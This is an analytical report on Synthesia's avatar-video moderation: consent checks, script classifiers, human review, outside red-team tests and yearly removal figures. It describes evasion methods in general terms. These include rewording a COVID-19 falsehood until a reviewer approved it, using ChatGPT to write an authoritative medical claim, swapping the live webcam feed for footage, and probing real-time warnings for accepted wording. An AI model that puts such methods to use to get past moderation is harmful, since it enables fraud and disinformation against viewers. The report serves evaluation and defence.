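Synthesia, which sells avatar videos mainly to businesses, relies partly on people to judge context. Its classifiers scan every script before the software renders a video, and human reviewers decide the less obvious cases. In 2024, outside testers got two forbidden videos through, one of which the classifiers had flagged but a reviewer approved. Synthesia also publishes removal figures. Automated removals rose steeply in 2025, but the figures can't show how many forbidden videos the company missed.

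This is direct evidence about a persona tool. Most of it comes from Synthesia, though, including the detailed results of the outside tests.

### From consent to appeal

A customer who wants an avatar of a real person needs that person's consent. In 2024, Synthesia's customers made avatars of themselves by recording live on a webcam, so someone else's photo or an old video shouldn't have been enough.

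Customers can also design an invented face, which has no real person behind it to give consent. Voica (2026), in *New security, privacy, and product policy updates for Synthesia 3.0*, explains that this feature uses image models from other companies. Synthesia bans avatars of celebrities, public figures and dead people, but for designed faces it now relies more on those companies' checks to block real likenesses. If customers describe the face in words, enforcement of this ban could depend on their wording, as it did with Sora 2, which blocked a head of state's name but once accepted a description of his role.

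Synthesia next checks the script with classifiers. Voica, Synthesia's head of corporate affairs and policy, writes in *Why we're partnering with Cinder* (2026) that the company trained them on its own past decisions and refined them using appeals, red-team results and customer feedback. The classifiers remove some content automatically, and human reviewers work around the clock on the other doubtful cases. In June 2026, Synthesia announced that it would add software from Cinder, which makes moderation tools. The software includes an AI agent that rechecks every classifier decision and sends a person only the cases that need judgement.

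A customer whose video fails moderation gets a general reason. Farley, in *How does Synthesia moderate content?*, says the company can't always give full details because withholding them helps stop people working around the rules. The customer can then ask for a review. Synthesia said in 2025 that it answered appeals within 48 hours, whereas HeyGen's policy doesn't promise a reply.

Two recent changes make it easier to reword a script. Synthesia now warns customers in real time when a script might break a rule, and it lets them edit and resubmit a rejected video. Previously, according to Voica, a customer could lose the whole video and all its earlier versions.

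Both changes help honest customers whose wording happens to be flagged, but a dishonest customer could use the same warnings to search for wording that the classifiers accept. That would partly defeat the purpose of keeping the detailed reasons secret. The risk is smaller if Synthesia counts failed attempts against the account.

### Propaganda and the rules for stock avatars

Synthesia supplies ready-made presenters, called stock avatars, some of which show paid actors. In late 2022, the pro-China propaganda network Spamouflage used the company's software to make news clips with fictitious anchors, according to the AI Incident Database's *Synthesia*. *News You Can Misuse* reports other clips in which Synthesia avatars spoke against the US or in favour of foreign governments. Tomlinson's *Crooks are hijacking AI avatars to use for cybercrime* describes a stock avatar called Noah playing a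 newscaster who questioned whether Venezuela was as damaged as the media had said.

The clips were not very convincing. Popular Science's *This fictitious news show is entirely produced by AI and deepfakes* noted the avatars' monotonous voices and stilted expressions. A consent check could not have stopped the clips, because the propagandists did not need to copy anyone and could use avatars that Synthesia had already made and offered to every customer.

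Synthesia's *Navigating the complexities of content moderation* (2024) attributes the company's tighter content rules to findings by Graphika, a firm that studies online influence campaigns, and reporting by the New York Times. Synthesia banned political content with stock avatars and limited news-like content to enterprise accounts. By 2025, it allowed political and news-like videos only from enterprise customers using custom avatars, which go through extensive security checks, according to *Introducing Futuresafe, our new responsible creation report* (Voica, 2025).

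These rules cover true statements as well as false ones, which makes them easier to enforce. Synthesia's classifiers need only detect that a stock avatar is reading something that sounds like news, without checking the facts. A paraphrase that still sounds like news would still break the rule.

Synthesia's review process burdens honest customers. In one of the 2024 tests, Synthesia rejected a factually accurate video about current affairs and cited its misinformation policy. The testers warned that such an explanation could confuse someone who had made an honest mistake. According to Voica, even a workplace safety video that mentions news reports of bad weather gets a careful review.

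Stock avatars also can't state opinions or personal preferences, appear in paid advertising on social media or television, or represent a real employee without disclosure. Custom avatars have more freedom, but the rules for them are harder to apply. Synthesia allows custom avatars in respectful satire that imitates famous people, but it also forbids using any avatar to impersonate anyone, living or dead. Someone has to decide which rule applies to a particular parody, and may not be able to tell from the script alone.

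### An altered COVID-19 falsehood

In summer 2024, Synthesia had two specialists from Risky Business Solutions spend a month trying to get harmful videos past its checks. One had been an analyst at the US National Security Agency, and the other had worked on influence operations for the US Air Force. They tried obvious and subtle requests. Synthesia reports that it blocked every attempt to make polarising, news-like videos or to promote dubious cryptocurrencies.

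One video containing a COVID-19 falsehood passed review after the testers changed it slightly. The automated system had flagged the altered version, but a human reviewer approved it by mistake. Synthesia asked the testers to try more videos of this kind, and none passed.

This is the nearest thing to a paraphrase test of Synthesia's checks, and the software did better than the human reviewer because it still detected the falsehood after the changes. The reviewer may have made a careless mistake, as Synthesia suggests, or the changes may have made the claim look more acceptable. Knowing whether a reviewer had also seen the original version would help distinguish between these explanations. Synthesia gives neither the number of attempts nor their languages, so the test can't provide a miss rate.

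### Thirty testers at a security conference

In October 2024, Synthesia took part in a larger exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises tests of AI systems, ran the exercise with NIST. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the testers came from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier online exercise with 457 people, and that the four companies whose products they tested had applied to take part. Companies that expected to do badly could therefore stay away.

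The only detailed test results for Synthesia come from Martin Tschammer, its head of security. The testers first tried to make avatars of people who had not consented. Some tried to copy celebrities or politicians, some combined one person's face with another's voice, and others replaced the live webcam feed with existing footage. Synthesia blocked all of these attempts.

Tschammer reports over 40 attempts to create avatars in total, but this may include legitimate ones. Each tester began by making an avatar of themselves to check that the system accepted honest requests. If all 30 did this and the total includes those avatars, only about ten attempts involved someone else's likeness.

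The testers then submitted over 75 scripts meant to break six of Synthesia's policies, which covered violence, hate, illegal goods, politics, banking fraud and medical information. Synthesia blocked every script except one, which made a confusing claim about sunlight and cancer. A tester had used ChatGPT to write it in an authoritative tone.

Both misses that Synthesia reported in 2024 were false or misleading medical claims. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but one would be plausible. Synthesia sells training videos to hospitals, so it can hardly ban everything that sounds medical, as it can with everything that sounds like news from a stock avatar. Its reviewers therefore have to know whether a medical claim is true.

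One of the blocked scripts expressed suicidal thoughts without using the word "suicide". A simple keyword list might well have missed it, so at least one part of the system was responding to meaning. Tschammer credits the detection systems but doesn't say whether software or a person made the final decision.

The testers' own accounts are less flattering but much vaguer. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, they found 139 new ways around the safeguards of the systems they tested, but the article does not give separate figures for the four companies. In the blog post *Red Teaming 2*, a tester with a humanities doctorate implies that the group succeeded against every product, including the avatar generator, but gives no examples. NIST never published the group's report, as the same tester's *unofficial publication* (2025)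 confirms.

These accounts don't necessarily contradict Tschammer's. The testers may have regarded one misleading video as a success. They also used risk categories from a NIST framework, so some results they counted as failures may not have broken Synthesia's own policies. Without the report, there is no independent count to compare with the company's.

### How much a small test can show

A perfect score in a small test is compatible with a fairly high failure rate. If a check fails at a rate p, the chance that it has no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 7.2%, a check would have no failures in 40 attempts about 5% of the time (0.928^40). By the usual 95% standard, a test with no failures in 40 attempts therefore can't rule out a failure rate of about 7%.

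If each attempt fails with probability p, the chance of at most one failure in 75 attempts is the chance of none plus the chance of exactly one, or (1 − p)^75 + 75p(1 − p)^74. This falls to 5% when p is about 6.2%.

| Test result | Observed failure rate | Highest rate the test can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 10 attempts | 0% | 26% |
| 0 failures in 40 attempts | 0% | 7.2% |
| 1 failure in 75 attempts | 1.3% | 6.2% |
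| 0 failures in 299 attempts | 0% | 1.0% |

If only ten of the avatar attempts involved another person's likeness, the first row applies, and the test would not rule out a success rate of one in four for such attempts.

Even these limits hold only if the attempts were independent and equally difficult. Thirty people working together at a conference share ideas, so 75 of their scripts probably provide less information than 75 scripts from people who never met. The result also applies only to the kinds of script they tried. Skilled testers may write harder scripts than most customers would, in which case Synthesia's miss rate in ordinary use could be lower, but a determined fraudster with more than a few days might do better than the testers.

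Someone who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 24% chance of at least one success if each attempt has a 1.3% chance of succeeding, and about a 72% chance if each has a 6.2% chance. Synthesia therefore depends partly on limiting repeated attempts. In the 2024 tests, it banned accounts for some violations, and it doesn't refund customers whose content breaks its policies. The company argues that submitting dozens of variations of a forbidden video would take a lot of time and money.

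### The RTBF investigation

RTBF, Belgium's French-language public broadcaster, investigated AI scams in the 2026 programme *IA, la fabrique à arnaques* ("AI, the scam factory"). It covered fake press articles and manipulated videos of public figures that lure people into fraudulent investments, according to AgoraVox's description, *Deepfakes, fausses plateformes de trading... IA, la fabrique à arnaques* (2026).

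RTBF also spent five months investigating such scams with Vlast, a news outlet in Kazakhstan. *Sinister Designs* (Loginova, Fisk and Morimont, 2026) describes how the Belgian television journalist Fanny Jandrain found a deepfake of herself recommending an online trading platform. The group behind it took millions of euros from people in Belgium and Germany. The fraud started with the video, and callers then persuaded victims to deposit more as their investments appeared to grow.

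For the programme, RTBF tried to make harmful content with several AI video tools. Voica reports that Synthesia refused to make non-consensual deepfakes, political propaganda, racist and xenophobic content, and cryptocurrency investment scams, while several other tools made all four. The Next Web's *Synthesia partners with Cinder to scale moderation before a frame renders* (2026) treats this as independent validation, but its account of the test adds nothing to Voica's. Neither account names the other tools or gives the number of attempts.

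If RTBF made only one request of each kind, Synthesia's perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of just over 50%. The comparison with other tools is more informative. Requests that succeeded elsewhere were at least realistic, so Synthesia's refusal of them suggests a real difference in enforcement. The 2024 test of politicians' voices also found large differences between companies selling similar products.

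Voica doesn't mention whether RTBF reworded the requests that Synthesia refused, or which languages it used. As a French-language broadcaster, RTBF may have used French, but French has plenty of training material, so refusals in French would be weak evidence of how well Synthesia's checks work in Hausa or Tajik.

### Removals and appeals in 2024 and 2025

Synthesia's figures cover millions of items, far more than any of these tests. Voica compares the company's moderation in 2024 and 2025. The appeal figures for 2024 come from his earlier post.

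| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked automatically | 6.56 million | 11.58 million |
| Automated removals | 314,403 | 841,957 |
| Items reaching human review | 792,586 | 441,086 |
| Manual removals | 138,692 | 70,272 |
| Appeals | about 5,500 | 12,450 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 21.5% | about 31% |

Voica gives two totals for manual review in 2025. He writes that reviewers "handled" 382,792 items, and in the next paragraph that 441,086 items reached human review. He doesn't explain the difference of 58,294. Appeals alone can't account for it, since there were only 12,450. Some items may have reached the queue but never received a decision, perhaps because the customer withdrew the video.

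Because of the discrepancy, it is unclear whether reviewers became more or less likely to remove the items that reached them. In 2024, they removed 17.5% of those items. In 2025, they removed 15.9% if the larger total is right and 18.4% if the smaller one is.

Whichever total is used, removals shifted from people to software. Automated systems made 69% of all removals in 2024 and 92% in 2025. The share of checked videos they removed also rose, from 4.8% to 7.3%, so growth in the number of videos doesn't fully explain the increase in automated removals.

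Several things could explain the rest. Customers may have submitted more forbidden scripts, or the classifiers may have become better at finding them or blocked more permitted scripts. Voica mentions a deliberate effort to catch problems earlier, which might mean that the software now checks some drafts more than once. If so, a customer who submits four versions of a forbidden script could add four removals to the total.

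These figures don't give the miss rate, which also depends on how many forbidden videos got through. Synthesia removed 912,229 items in 2025, counting both automated and manual removals. If all of those removals were correct, the published counts would be the same whether the checks missed 1% of forbidden items (about 9,200) or 10% (about 101,000).

Synthesia could estimate how many forbidden videos it approves by having people check a random sample of approved videos. If, hypothetically, they found 20 violations in 10,000 videos, or 0.2%, that would mean about 21,000 forbidden items among the 10.7 million Synthesia approved in 2025, and a miss rate of about 2.3%. The sample would have to include videos that no classifier had flagged, since human reviewers don't normally see those.

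Appeals provide some evidence about wrongful removals. About 3,900 appeals succeeded in 2025, equal to 0.4% of that year's removals. The true share of wrongful removals was probably at least that high, because many customers would rather change a few words than appeal. If all removals had been wrong at the same rate as the appealed ones, the total would have been about 280,000. That is almost certainly too high, because customers with a good case have more reason to appeal.

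The success rate of appeals rose by almost half between the two years. Voica considers the 2025 result what one would expect from a system that consistently catches real violations and still corrects its errors. But appeals come from people whose videos Synthesia blocked, so they provide no information about violations it missed. The rise could mean that the software blocked more permitted videos or that reviewers became more lenient on appeal.

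By April 2026, Synthesia had acknowledged that wrongful blocks were a problem. Voica said the company had deliberately made its first automated checks strict and was now working with outside suppliers to reduce false positives. Better classifiers could reduce them without letting more forbidden scripts through, but raising the blocking threshold would probably let more through. Future appeal figures will also be harder to interpret because customers can now edit and resubmit a rejected video, so fewer may appeal even if the checks are wrong just as often.

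Synthesia terminated 787 accounts for repeated violations in 2025, about one for every 1,160 removals. That is surprisingly few for a company that presents bans as a deterrent. Most removals may have involved honest mistakes, and a single business account can have many users. But the figure also suggests that customers can often try again after a script is rejected without losing their account.

### What human reviewers add

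Human review can reduce misses or increase them, depending on which videos the reviewers see. Reviewers who check only flagged scripts never see the ones the classifier missed, and they can mistakenly approve some that it flagged correctly, as happened with the COVID-19 video. The usual calculation for layered checks therefore doesn't apply.

Suppose a classifier misses 10% of forbidden scripts and wrongly flags 5% of permitted ones. A reviewer then checks every flagged script, mistakenly releasing 5% of the forbidden ones and correctly releasing 80% of the permitted ones. Adding the reviewer raises the miss rate from 10% to 14.5% (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) but lowers the false positive rate from 5% to 1%.

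The company can use that benefit to make the classifier more sensitive. Suppose that at a lower threshold, it misses only 4% of forbidden scripts but flags 20% of permitted ones:

| Arrangement | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 10% | 5% |
| Classifier, then reviewer | 14.5% | 1% |
| More sensitive classifier, then reviewer | 8.8% | 4% |

With these invented rates, the last arrangement makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than the classifier alone. But reviewers have to read four times as many permitted scripts, so the arrangement works only if the company employs enough reviewers.

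Synthesia has instead been moving away from human review. It sent a little over half as many items to human reviewers in 2025 as in 2024, while the number its software checked grew by 77%. The classifiers may have become accurate enough to decide more cases correctly, in which case customers lost nothing. Otherwise, the software is now making some decisions that used to benefit from human judgement. The removal counts are consistent with both explanations.

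Even the smaller number of human decisions leaves room for error. In 2024, reviewers let through about 654,000 of the roughly 793,000 flagged items they examined. If 1% of those approvals were wrong, about 6,500 forbidden items got through. A reviewer who finds that more than four in five flags are false alarms may also trust the flags less, although Synthesia's figures can't show whether this happens.

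Cinder's AI agent could reduce one of these problems. Because it reviews every classifier decision, it should also check scripts that the classifiers approved, whereas human reviewers check only flagged items. It may add little, though, in a language that both the agent and the classifiers handle badly.

Synthesia also retrains the software on reviewers' decisions, which passes on their mistakes as well as their knowledge. Unless someone had noticed the error, the approved COVID-19 video could have taught the classifiers to accept similar falsehoods. The software also learns nothing from forbidden scripts it fails to flag, because no reviewer corrects the mistake.

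Outsiders can report some of these misses to Synthesia, which changed its rules on political content after outside researchers found propaganda made with its avatars. Voica's yearly figures don't include the number of reports or how many proved justified. The number of justified reports would be a useful minimum for misses, although viewers can report a video to Synthesia only if they know or suspect that its software made it.

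### Reviewing scripts in more than 160 languages

Synthesia sells its videos in more than 160 languages. Voica's two summaries of the yearly figures don't break down removals, appeals or errors by language. Farley describes reviewers who understand context and apply the rules thoughtfully but doesn't mention which languages they read, and even a team that works day and night may have no one who reads Amharic, for example.

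The new software may not cover every language either. According to The Next Web, Cinder's classifiers support more than 100 languages. The two companies may count languages and dialects differently, but Synthesia could still have to rely on its own classifiers in dozens of languages. Classifiers can also be less accurate in some supported languages than in others, as the UbuntuGuard results for African languages showed.

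A reviewer who can't read a script's language would presumably use machine translation. That may be enough to recognize an open threat or an obvious investment scam. But if the translation loses a slur, the reviewer might release a script that the classifier had correctly flagged. A fluent reviewer wouldn't help much in a language where the classifier misses most forbidden scripts, because few of those scripts would reach the reviewer.

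The outside tests don't fill this gap, because neither Synthesia, in its account of the 2024 red team, nor Tschammer, in his account of the October exercise, says which languages the testers used. Some testers at the October exercise clearly could work in languages other than English, since The Decoder reports that testers got Meta's Llama model to give information about joining terrorist groups by writing in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. They may have tried the same languages on Synthesia, but The Decoder's examples of non-English requests concern only Llama.

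In late 2024, Humane Intelligence ran a separate exercise with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority that tested language models for bias across nine Asia-Pacific countries and their languages. Kennedy and colleagues describe the method as easy to use elsewhere, so an avatar company could adapt it to scripts that break its rules.

To show that the failure rate in a language is probably below 1%, Synthesia would need about 300 test attempts without a single failure, or roughly 48,000 attempts for 160 languages. It could start with the languages its customers use most and those in which its classifiers had the least training material. Native speakers would have to write the scripts, including reworded versions of each, and judge a sample of the videos Synthesia had already approved.

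Publishing appeal figures by language would be much easier, since Synthesia presumably knows the language of each script. If appeals succeeded unusually often in one language, that would suggest the checks block too many permitted videos in that language. A low number of removals would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that customers rarely break the rules in that language or that nobody notices when they do.
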